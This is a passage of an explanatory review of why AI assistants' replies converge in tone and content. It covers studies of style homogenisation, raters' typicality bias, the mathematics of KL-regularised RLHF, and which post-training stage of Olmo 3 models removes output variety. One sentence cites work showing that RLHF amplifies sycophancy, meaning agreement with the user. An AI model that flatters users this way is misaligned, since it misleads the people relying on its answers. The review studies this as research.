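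The complaint that assistants "all sound the same" is therefore too strong as a claim about tone. Someone who switched assistants would probably get similar ideas, expressed with similar feelings, but might notice a different greeting, length and format. It is more common to stay with one assistant and see the same mannerisms repeatedly, which may be what many users have in mind. Models could still be similarly formal and polite, since Qiu and colleagues didn't measure either quality directly.

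Changes over time also depend on the measure. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The embedding distance between models fell by 10 per cent, in line with Patel and colleagues' result, while the difference in stock closings more than doubled. The models' sizes and designs changed over the same period, so the trend has no single clear cause. The commercial models among the 18 were small, cheap versions, and larger ones may behave differently.

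### When people's own writing passes through a model

Suppose instead that ten of Sam's friends each write their own excuse and ask a model to tidy it up. The excuses will still differ, but their style could become more similar.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested this with a score for the complexity of a text's writing. They looked at the variance of the score, which is large when some people write simply and others elaborately, and small when everyone writes at about the same level. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the study's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports that the study analysed more than 880,000 texts and that variance fell by 21 to 50 per cent after rewriting. These two figures come largely from different parts of the research.

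Most of the texts come from a correlational study of about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 abstracts of computer science papers from 2018 onwards. In all three collections, variance declined after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Changes in the share of texts that a detector flagged as machine-written helped predict later changes in variance on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline, because the abstracts were already growing more uniform before the release. The Reddit analysis also looked back over 20 months at a time in a series only 83 months long, which leaves little data to test the relationship.

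The percentages come from a controlled experiment in which Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The originals and the rewrites differ only in what the model changed, so any change in variance comes from the model. The main results cover two instructions, to rephrase the text or to correct its syntax and grammar, which makes twelve combinations of model, instruction and source. Variance fell by roughly 21 to 50 per cent in nine of them, and by 16 and 18 per cent in two others. It rose by 23 per cent when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts, though that could be chance.

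Two further studies applied the same kind of rewriting to texts by writers whose age, politics, personality or other traits were known. Programs that guess these traits from writing did worse on the rewritten versions, by about six points on a 100-point accuracy score. They also tended to misjudge the writers as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic. Sourati and colleagues had trained the programs on the original texts, so some of the drop may have occurred because the rewritten prose differed from the training texts, rather than because it contained less information about the writers. They also checked how traits correlated with the use of particular words. For example, rewriting largely removed the link between gender and negative emotion words, but the link between neuroticism and those words remained. These links are correlations, but the comparison before and after rewriting is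 experimental.

The models in those experiments are now old. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were current in March 2026. Each model revised 300 personal stories, from sources such as Reddit and oral histories, three times, with a different instruction each time: to improve the story while preserving its meaning, simply to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone". Van Nuenen compared the 2,700 revisions with the originals on 13 markers of style.

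When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each of the 13 markers in the same direction as one another. On average, contractions fell by 31 per cent and first-person pronouns by 9 per cent, while commas rose by 67 per cent. GPT-5.4, for example, changed one writer's "I'm absolutely broken" to "I am absolutely broken". Leaving out the word "improve" made almost no difference. Asking the models to keep the writer's voice reduced the average size of the changes by about a third. This worked well for contractions, which GPT-5.4 and Claude then used slightly more than the writers had. It did little to preserve first-person pronouns.

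Van Nuenen also measured the spread of 58 style features across the stories, because a model can shift every story in the same direction without making them more alike. If it added five commas to each story, the stories would differ in commas as much as before. The spread narrowed on 78 per cent of the features for Claude, 74 per cent for Gemini and 60 per cent for GPT-5.4. Contractions, for example, fell sharply in the transcribed oral histories and rose slightly in a set of written recollections that were formal to begin with, so the two kinds of story became more alike in this respect. A program that tried to match each revision to its original by style alone succeeded 14.3 per cent of the time for GPT-5.4, 1.7 per cent for Claude and 1.0 per cent for Gemini, compared with 0.3 per cent for guessing.

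The two sets of experiments are good evidence that models narrow the style of what they edit, and that asking them not to helps only partly. Neither compared models with human editors, though, and a newspaper's copy desk also makes its contributors sound alike. The researchers also accepted every rewrite in full, whereas a person texting Sam might keep the corrected spelling but put "ugh" back in.

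People may also pick up a model's words without pasting in its text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, using words that had followed a similar trend before its release and that ChatGPT doesn't favour. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above that estimate. The share later dropped below the estimate, after the word had become notorious and OpenAI's newer models used it less, but "boast" and "meticulous" remained elevated. In a separate experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random.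 After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud and used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, though a popular chatbot talks with far more people than any one person does. The experiment tested single words a few minutes later, not a lasting change in tone.

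## How example answers and ratings favour the typical reply

Sargent's near-identical cancellations could have several causes. The model may have learned from example answers that were alike, raters may have preferred the most expected reply, or the optimisation may have turned raters' mild preference for that reply into a near-certainty that the model would give it. All three could be true, since training usually includes all of these steps, but the evidence for each is of a different kind.

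### Imitation copies the range of the examples

During supervised fine-tuning, the model's penalty for each example answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $-\log q(y \mid x)$, where $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gave that answer. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. Suppose 60 per cent of the people writing examples would cancel on Sam with "so sorry" and 40 per cent with "ugh, can't". The model with the lowest average penalty would write "so sorry" 60 per cent of the time and "ugh, can't" 40 per cent of the time, so its replies would be as varied as the writers'.

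Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested how close real models come to this. They measured uniformity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match or, in a softer version, by how similar two answers are on average, and divided the model's figure by the figure for people. At a ratio of 2, the model in effect chooses among half as many answers as people do. They fine-tuned four small post-trained models on people's responses to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough examples all four came close to 1. On programs that people had written to solve coding problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

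They also proved that a good imitator can't be much more uniform than the people it imitates. If $p$ is the distribution of people's answers, the model's chance of repeating itself differs from people's by at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over people's answers, and shrinks to zero as the model's predictions become perfect. With too few examples, the error can go in either direction.

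Imitation alone therefore doesn't narrow the range of a model's answers, but the examples it imitates may already lack variety. The surveys collected many different people's answers to the same question, whereas Ouyang and colleagues' example answers came from about 40 contractors, and the OpenAssistant volunteers had instructions to keep their tone consistent. A model could match such examples perfectly and still give far more uniform answers than people in general.

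A consistent slant in the examples also spreads beyond the prompts they cover. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with answers always from the same side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. After training on only a small fraction of the data, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics absent from the training data. The experiment concerned values, but courtesy might spread the same way if every example is courteous.

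### The chat template as a cue

Chat software wraps a user's words in a template before passing them to the model. The template is a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The examples used in fine-tuning have the same markers, so a model can learn to associate them with the assistant register.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models nine tasks, including finishing stories, answering everyday questions and recommending books, both with the full template and as a bare instruction. For six tasks, they collected ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. For the other three, they collected 1,024 answers and measured how evenly these spread over topics, places or titles. The bare instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations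 of model and task. On one set of short stories, the average distance for Llama 3 was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 with the bare instruction. Requests for random news produced mostly science headlines with the template, while the bare instruction also brought sport, health and politics.

Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones didn't restore the variety, and reducing them to the plain words "user" and "assistant" helped only a little. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. Asking the model to be creative helped with some tasks but had little effect on stories.

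Some of this extra variety may be of little use. A model given a bare instruction may continue it like a document or wander off the subject, and such bad answers still add to the variety measured by embedding distance. When Yun and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 805 questions, the templated answers won more often than the bare ones.

They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same examples without any markers. It did better still on that quality test, and its answers were more varied than the templated model's on eight of the nine tasks. The bare answers may therefore be poor partly because their format differs from the one used in training. The results also suggest that the markers have an effect of their own, beyond the content of the examples. Perhaps they help a model keep a separate, narrow manner for assistant replies. Someone texting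 Sam through a chat app can't test this, because the app adds the template automatically.

### Raters' taste for the expected

After a model learns to imitate example answers, it is trained using ratings. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer familiar, expected text even when it is no better. The idea comes from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to find statements truer when they are easy to process.

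To test this, they used the probability that a base model gives to a reply as a measure of how typical it is. Leaving out a noise term, they assume that raters' scores follow

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the reply really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. If $\alpha$ is zero, raters don't care how predictable the text is. If it is positive, the more predictable of two equally good replies gets the higher score.

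The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the more predictable reply tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When a reply's predictability relative to its rival rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

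They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. Raters chose the more probable reply about 54 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets had no separate correctness rating to hold constant. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset, and another mixed different kinds of rating.

Even the HelpSteer result doesn't establish that raters like familiarity itself. Garbled or rambling replies are also improbable, and raters aren't biased when they mark them down. The pairs were matched on correctness, but they can still differ in clarity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that generated text is worse when it is either very improbable or very probable. So a positive $\alpha$ probably combines a taste for the familiar with a reasonable dislike of bad writing.

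Companies also use language models as raters, and these too tend to favour typical text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research finding that LLM judges seem to prefer their own writing because they prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes what it prefers as a judge. Reward models may have narrower preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares their scores with how typical each reply is of particular model families, and suggests that they may reward styles that were common in their training data. Those styles could be typical of chatbots rather than of people.

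### What else raters reward

We can't infer from a reply's typicality whether raters like courtesy or formality. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, examined such traits one at a time. They had a language model mark which of two replies was, for example, more formal, and compared its marks with the human raters' choices. Their measure multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait differs. It runs from -1 to 1, and zero means the trait doesn't help predict the raters' choices.

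In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between replies from two anonymous models, voters most favoured structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16). Factual correctness scored 0.11 and confidence 0.10. Voters tended to reject replies that were concise (-0.09), evasive (-0.07) or open about their own limits (-0.05). A two-line text to Sam has little room for headings or examples, so a model trained on these votes would learn habits that suit other kinds of request.

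The evidence on formality and politeness depends on the dataset. In MultiPref, where experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all rated the same 10,000 pairs, formal language scored 0.10 to 0.13 for people and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo. Experts generally rewarded the same traits less strongly than non-experts, and the model rewarded them most strongly. In PRISM, which contains about 8,000 conversations centred on controversial and value-laden subjects, raters preferred more polite and less casual language. This preference may not carry over to small talk, since people may well want more courtesy from a stranger discussing abortion than from a friend in a casual chat.

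Ratings don't always favour stiff replies. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released. Findeis and colleagues found the Arena version far more enthusiastic and talkative than the public one, and less formal. The comparison doesn't show why Meta made the versions different, but an assistant can evidently score well without sounding formal.

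All these figures are correlations. Long replies tend to have more formatting and more examples, so a voter who wanted examples would also appear to favour length. The individual effects are also small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes that length, sentiment and politeness each have only a limited influence on which reply people prefer.

The words that tuned models overuse are less direct evidence, since they show the outcome of training rather than the raters' choices. In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) gave six pairs of base and tuned models the first halves of 42,000 medical abstracts written before ChatGPT. They then compared the share of 50-word passages containing each word in the models' continuations and in the real second halves. To find words that post-training had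 made more common, they scored each word by taking the tuned model's excess over people or over its base model, whichever was smaller, and subtracting any excess of the base model over people. If a word appears in 10 per cent of human passages, 12 per cent of the base model's and 20 per cent of the tuned model's, its score is 8 minus 2, or 6 points.

"Furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" all scored highly. "Suggest" did not, because the base models overused it about as much as the tuned ones. Many high-scoring words were ordinary scientific vocabulary, which Juzek and colleagues take as a sign that models amplify wording that is already typical. This fits the theory of typicality bias, but the models were set to always pick the most probable next word, which favours common words anyway. Like Reinhart and colleagues' comparison, this one also can't separate the effects of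 example answers from those of ratings. Tuned models were closer to people than base models in five of the six families by the overall measure, which includes small words and punctuation, but that advantage shrank or reversed for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

Typicality can't explain every word that assistants overuse. People rarely write "tapestry", and Reinhart and colleagues found that base models were close to human rates on most features, so making a base model's probable words even more probable shouldn't make "tapestry" common. It more likely came from the example answers or from ratings that favoured ornate prose.

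### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Even slight preferences among raters can make a model's replies much alike, because training can enlarge them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a similar account of agreement with the user. In its idealised analysis, the model moves in whichever direction the raters lean on average.

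The mathematics of the KL penalty explains how this can happen. The formula for the penalty given earlier used $\beta$ for the penalty's weight. From here on it is simpler to follow Dierking and colleagues and let $\beta$ be one divided by that weight, so that a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Averaged over the model's replies, the objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

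where $\pi_0$ is the model before preference tuning. The best possible model, $\pi^*$, has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each reply keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For any two replies A and B, $Z(x)$ cancels out:

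$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{\beta (r_A - r_B)}$$

Suppose A is "So sorry, I need to cancel dinner tonight" and B is "ugh can't do tonight", and the starting model is equally likely to write either. Let the reward model score A higher by 0.4, and let $\beta$ be 10. By the reward model's formula, a gap of 0.4 means that only about 60 per cent of raters prefer A. But tuning raises the odds in favour of A to $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, so the tuned model writes A about 98 per cent of the time.

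Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give a general formula for two replies in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share $p$ of raters prefers a reply, its probability after tuning is proportional to its starting probability times $p^\beta$. They report that developers typically use penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1, which correspond to $\beta$ from 100 down to 10. The table applies the formula to two replies that start equally likely.

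| Raters who prefer A | Tuned model writes A, $\beta = 10$ | Tuned model writes A, $\beta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A slight majority therefore becomes near-certainty only when the penalty is weak enough. With a $\beta$ of 10, a 51 per cent majority hardly changes anything. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the same process makes a model settle on one of two synonyms that people like about equally. This happens only if the synonyms' scores differ, because equal scores leave the starting proportions unchanged. The difference needn't reflect anyone's taste. If a reward model happens to score two equally good wordings 0.4 apart, the effect is the same as that of a real 60 per cent majority.

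Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the tuned model practically ignores minority tastes. They stress that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a 51–49 split is enough to make the model that earns the most reward choose the majority's reply every time. With the penalty, the result also depends on which replies the starting model favoured. Stopping training early reduces the effect, but training still moves the model towards a distribution of replies that doesn't match people's tastes.

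### Is it a mistake to follow the majority?

Whether preference collapse is an error depends on what the model is for. If 80 per cent of users want the apologetic text, 20 per cent want the blunt one, and nothing in the prompt shows who is asking, a model that always apologises pleases 80 per cent of them. A model that apologises 80 per cent of the time pleases only 68 per cent ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). Following the majority is therefore the better policy for a single reply to a stranger. It works badly for someone who wants several different ideas, or for a simulation of how a population would answer, and the minority get the text they want only if they ask for it.

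Raters may also disagree because some of them make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, the dataset used for training, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random noise. If 60 per cent of raters spot a mistake and the rest miss it, turning 60 into 98 is an improvement, but the formula does the same when raters differ in taste.

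Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective to blame. Both Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the goal of maximising average reward and argues that the penalty "merely opposes this pressure". The disagreement is smaller than it looks. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

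$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_0(y)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger when the model spreads its probability over more replies, so the first part encourages variety. The second part favours replies that the starting model already found likely. Removing the penalty would make collapse worse, because training would then maximise only the reward. Slocum and colleagues object that one weight controls both parts, so a developer who lowers it to let the model differ more from the starting model also gives up variety. Some researchers have changed the objective to separate the two.

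*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also says that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best model under the penalty gives some probability to every reply that the starting model could have written. This is true only in a strict sense. In the example, B survives at 2 per cent, and most users would never see it. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective reduces diversity by construction, whichever algorithm is used to optimise it. One of the settings they point to is equal rewards. If the starting model writes one good reply 95 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, equal scores leave those shares unchanged.

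### When raters simply prefer the typical

Typicality bias fits into the same solution. Suppose all the replies under consideration are equally good, so that the reward is just $\alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$. Since $e^{\alpha\beta \log \pi_0}$ equals $\pi_0^{\alpha\beta}$, the solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha\beta}$$

A starting model might write three different messages cancelling dinner 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 10, the exponent is 3. Cubing the shares gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and rescaling them to total 100 per cent gives about 88.5, 11.1 and 0.4 per cent. The chance that two users get the same text rises from 46 to about 80 per cent, even though no rater thought the common version was better.

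Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker, so it should matter most for requests with many acceptable answers. For a question with one right answer, differences in quality should outweigh the bias. When the researchers asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it told the same joke each time, about a flat tyre and a fork in the road. When they asked for several jokes together with their probabilities, it gave five different ones, which shows that the model could still produce others.

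The data support the direction of the effect much better than its size. The cube is only an illustration, and the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 can't replace it, because Zhang and colleagues' theory uses the probability of the whole reply, while their regression uses the average log-probability per token (the small piece of text a model writes at each step). Putting 0.57 straight into the formula with a $\beta$ of 10 would give an exponent of 6.7. For a 200-token reply, the estimate has to be divided by 200 first, which gives an exponent of only about 1.03. Even that could matter, because the total probabilities of long replies differ by enormous factors.

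The derivation also assumes that tuning starts from the same model that is used to measure what raters find typical. In practice, tuning usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. If those examples have made a courteous apology the most likely reply, sharpening will favour the apology, even if a different reply was typical in the base model's training text.

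### From the formula to a real model

All these results describe the best possible model for a given objective, and training may stop well short of it. They also assume that a single score, turned into probabilities by the logistic formula, captures how people choose. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one can change its replies to others.

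Dierking and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how far the theory applies. Besides imitation, they used RLHF on a Llama 3.1 model and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, again rewarding one side of a cultural divide. Longer training made the rewarded side more dominant by default, as the theory predicts. But in most runs every preference pair favoured the same side, so these runs don't test how training affects a 55 per cent majority.

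Under the formula alone, a user could escape the default by asking for the other side, because that request is a different prompt with its own scores. But in the experiments, the models also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to, and a weaker penalty made them worse still. If the same holds for tone, someone who asks for a blunt text to Sam may still get an apologetic one.

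## At which training stage the variety is lost

Imitation, ratings and optimisation can each narrow a model's answers, so we can't tell from theory alone which of them did so in a real assistant. In an early comparison of the stages, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF generalised better to unfamiliar prompts than supervised fine-tuning did, but produced less varied answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning had different effects on two kinds of variety, in the model's next-token predictions and in its finished answers.

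Later studies disagreed about which training stage reduces variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that researchers had attributed the loss to DPO in story writing and to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning, without examining the effect of the training data. The paper therefore compares models that went through the same stages with different data.

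### Thirteen versions of one model

The study used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published the training data and a copy of the model after every stage. It covers 13 copies, all with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 were trained from it by three routes.

The Think route produces a reasoning model. Its developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then applied DPO and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct route has the same three stages but produces a model that answers directly. Its 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including three of OpenAI's GPT models, and left out the reasoning. The developers started Instruct from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model, which complicates the comparison.

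RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on example answers or preference pairs. Its six versions differ in what the training rewarded (mathematics, code, following instructions or a general set of tasks) and in how long the training lasted.

Each of the 13 models wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts. The tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories, requests from real users and the controversial questions in PRISM. Karouzos and colleagues removed any chain of thought before measuring, so their results cover only the final answers.

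They measured variety in four ways. One score counts distinct sequences of words, with an adjustment for length. Another is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which mostly reflects meaning. For the third, a classifier judges whether the answers contradict one another. The fourth, the Vendi score, turns the embedding similarities into an effective number of different answers:

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

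The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the 16-by-16 table of similarities, divided by 16. Each is roughly the share of the answers that belong to one cluster. The score ranges from 1, when all sixteen answers are identical, to 16, when they have nothing in common. If fifteen are identical and the last has nothing in common with them, the score is about 1.26.

### Most of the loss came with the example answers

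The table shows the percentage of the base model's variety in meaning that each stage removed or restored. The RL-Zero figures are averages over its six versions.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | RL-Zero keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 93 |
| Controversial questions (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 95 |
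| Real users' requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 | 89 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 100 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 | 71 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 95 |

Think lost 62 per cent of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and its two later stages had no net effect. Instruct lost 38 per cent during supervised fine-tuning and another 23 during DPO. The two ended with similar shares of the base model's variety, 38 per cent for Think and 34 for Instruct. RL-Zero kept a median of 94 per cent across the tasks.

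Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training examples. Think imitated two teachers with related training, whose answers were presumably much alike, so it had little variety left for DPO to remove. Instruct learned from broader examples and so had more variety to lose later. This fits Skobelev and colleagues' proof that a model that imitates its examples well can't be much more uniform than they are. But the two sets of examples also differed in subject matter and format, and Karouzos and colleagues didn't train models that differed only in the number of teachers. They write only that the collapse "co-varies" with the data, and leave the direct test to future work.

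Their conclusion that broader data moved Instruct's sharpest drop to DPO holds for the news summaries and several reasoning tasks, but not for the average or for the tasks that most resemble a chat. On PRISM, WildBench, the stories and a set of general requests, Instruct had lost 47 to 65 per cent of its variety by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and lost only another 2 to 15 during DPO.

These numbers are hard to interpret because Instruct started from Think and inherited much of its early loss of variety. Across all tasks, the second round of fine-tuning restored a median of 40 per cent of the variety that Think had lost, so training on example answers can increase variety as well as reduce it. On WildBench, though, the average distance between answers fell further, from 0.160 to 0.129. The effect of training the base model directly on the Instruct examples is unknown.

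Other studies also point to supervised fine-tuning, with reservations. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compares the same three stages on open-ended questions and finds the answers "already strikingly similar" after the first stage. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in the variety of stories written by models in a public RLHF pipeline, and both DPO and PPO (a common algorithm for RLHF) reduced it further. According to that paper, though, each stage's effect depends on the training recipe and the model's size. Size could matter a good deal here, since all the Olmo 3 models in the main study are small. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base and tuned models of several sizes and finds that larger tuned models generally tell less varied stories than smaller ones.

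### More varied words for the same content

For stories, the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, and the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. But the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Wording became more varied on ten of the 15 tasks and less varied on the other five (two sets of mathematics problems, two of programming problems and one of news summaries). Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that the tuned models express the same content in different words. Qiu and colleagues found something similar when they compared models from different companies.

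Part of the rise may come from less repetition within each answer. The wording score counts distinct phrases across all 16 answers together, so it also drops when a single answer keeps repeating itself. Base models are prone to this, and one in Reinhart and colleagues' study kept writing "Deborah". A model that merely stopped repeating itself would therefore score higher, even if its 16 stories were worded no more differently from one another than before.

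An LLM judge rated the final Think model's stories above the base model's in 97 per cent of comparisons, though they were less varied. A reader who wants one story would presumably accept less variety in exchange for better quality, but a reader who wants ten might not.

### Answering without the chain of thought

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think model's answers are alike because it reasons its way to the same plan every time. They put an empty block of reasoning at the start of its reply, so that it had to answer at once. They conclude that this restores no variety and that the collapse lies in the model's weights rather than in the format.

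Their figures support this for 12 of the 15 tasks, where the average distance between answers changed by less than 0.06 in either direction. For stories, for example, it rose from 0.20 to 0.25, still far below the base model's 0.54. The three summarisation tasks are exceptions. For summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. For the two sets of news summaries, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22 in one and from 0.09 to 0.17 in the other.

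The summaries also got much worse without the chain of thought. The judge rated the model's summaries of Reddit posts better than the reference summaries 38 per cent of the time with it, and only 12.5 per cent without it. On one of the news sets, the rate dropped from 98 to 50 per cent. Some of the recovered variety is probably just variation among bad summaries. So it is too strong to claim that suppressing the reasoning never restores variety, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that a reasoning model would write Sam a fresher message if it skipped the thinking.

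### Removing mistakes or removing alternatives

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss of variety isn't a problem. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate it from the loss of good answers, using six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the average distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, and then between only the correct ones. The second figure should hardly change if the model has only dropped mistakes, but it should also fall if the model has stopped giving some good answers.

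On IFEval, a set of requests with checkable conditions on the form of the answer, even the correct answers became less varied. From the base model to the final Think model, the distance fell from 0.349 to 0.196 for all answers and from 0.333 to 0.187 for correct ones, so nearly the whole drop remains when incorrect answers are excluded. Karouzos and colleagues put the share that remains at 83 per cent for the task overall.

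On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, they put it below 10 per cent. Most of the base model's variety there came from programs that didn't work. From the base model to the final Instruct model, the distance fell from 0.411 to 0.093 for all answers, but only from 0.123 to 0.091 for correct ones.

The evidence for this second result is weak, though. The base model wrote a working program at least once in 16 attempts for only 14 per cent of the 164 problems. Its correct answers can be compared with one another on at most 23 problems, and those were probably easy ones with few sensible solutions. Instruct solved nearly all the problems at least once.

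A message cancelling dinner is more like an IFEval task than a Python problem. Almost any draft that tells Sam dinner is cancelled will do, so there are few mistakes to remove, and if the drafts are nearly identical, acceptable alternatives must have been lost. However, an answer only has to meet the formal conditions to pass IFEval, so a rambling one from the base model may pass as easily as a good one. Some of the lost alternatives were therefore probably not worth keeping.

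### What RL-Zero's variety is worth

RL-Zero's 94 per cent might suggest that reinforcement learning does not cause the loss of variety. But leaving out the other stages would probably not give developers a varied and capable assistant, because RL-Zero's answers were only about as good as the base model's. Its six versions solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. The judge preferred most versions' stories to the base model's only about half the time, as we would expect if the stories were equally good.

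RL-Zero kept the base model's variety largely because it still wrote like the base model. Its rewards were for tasks such as mathematics and code, and in most versions they didn't push the model to change how it told a story. This also explains why training without a KL penalty did little damage, although the theory predicts that removing the penalty makes collapse worse. A checker gives every correct solution the same reward, so it doesn't favour one good answer over another.

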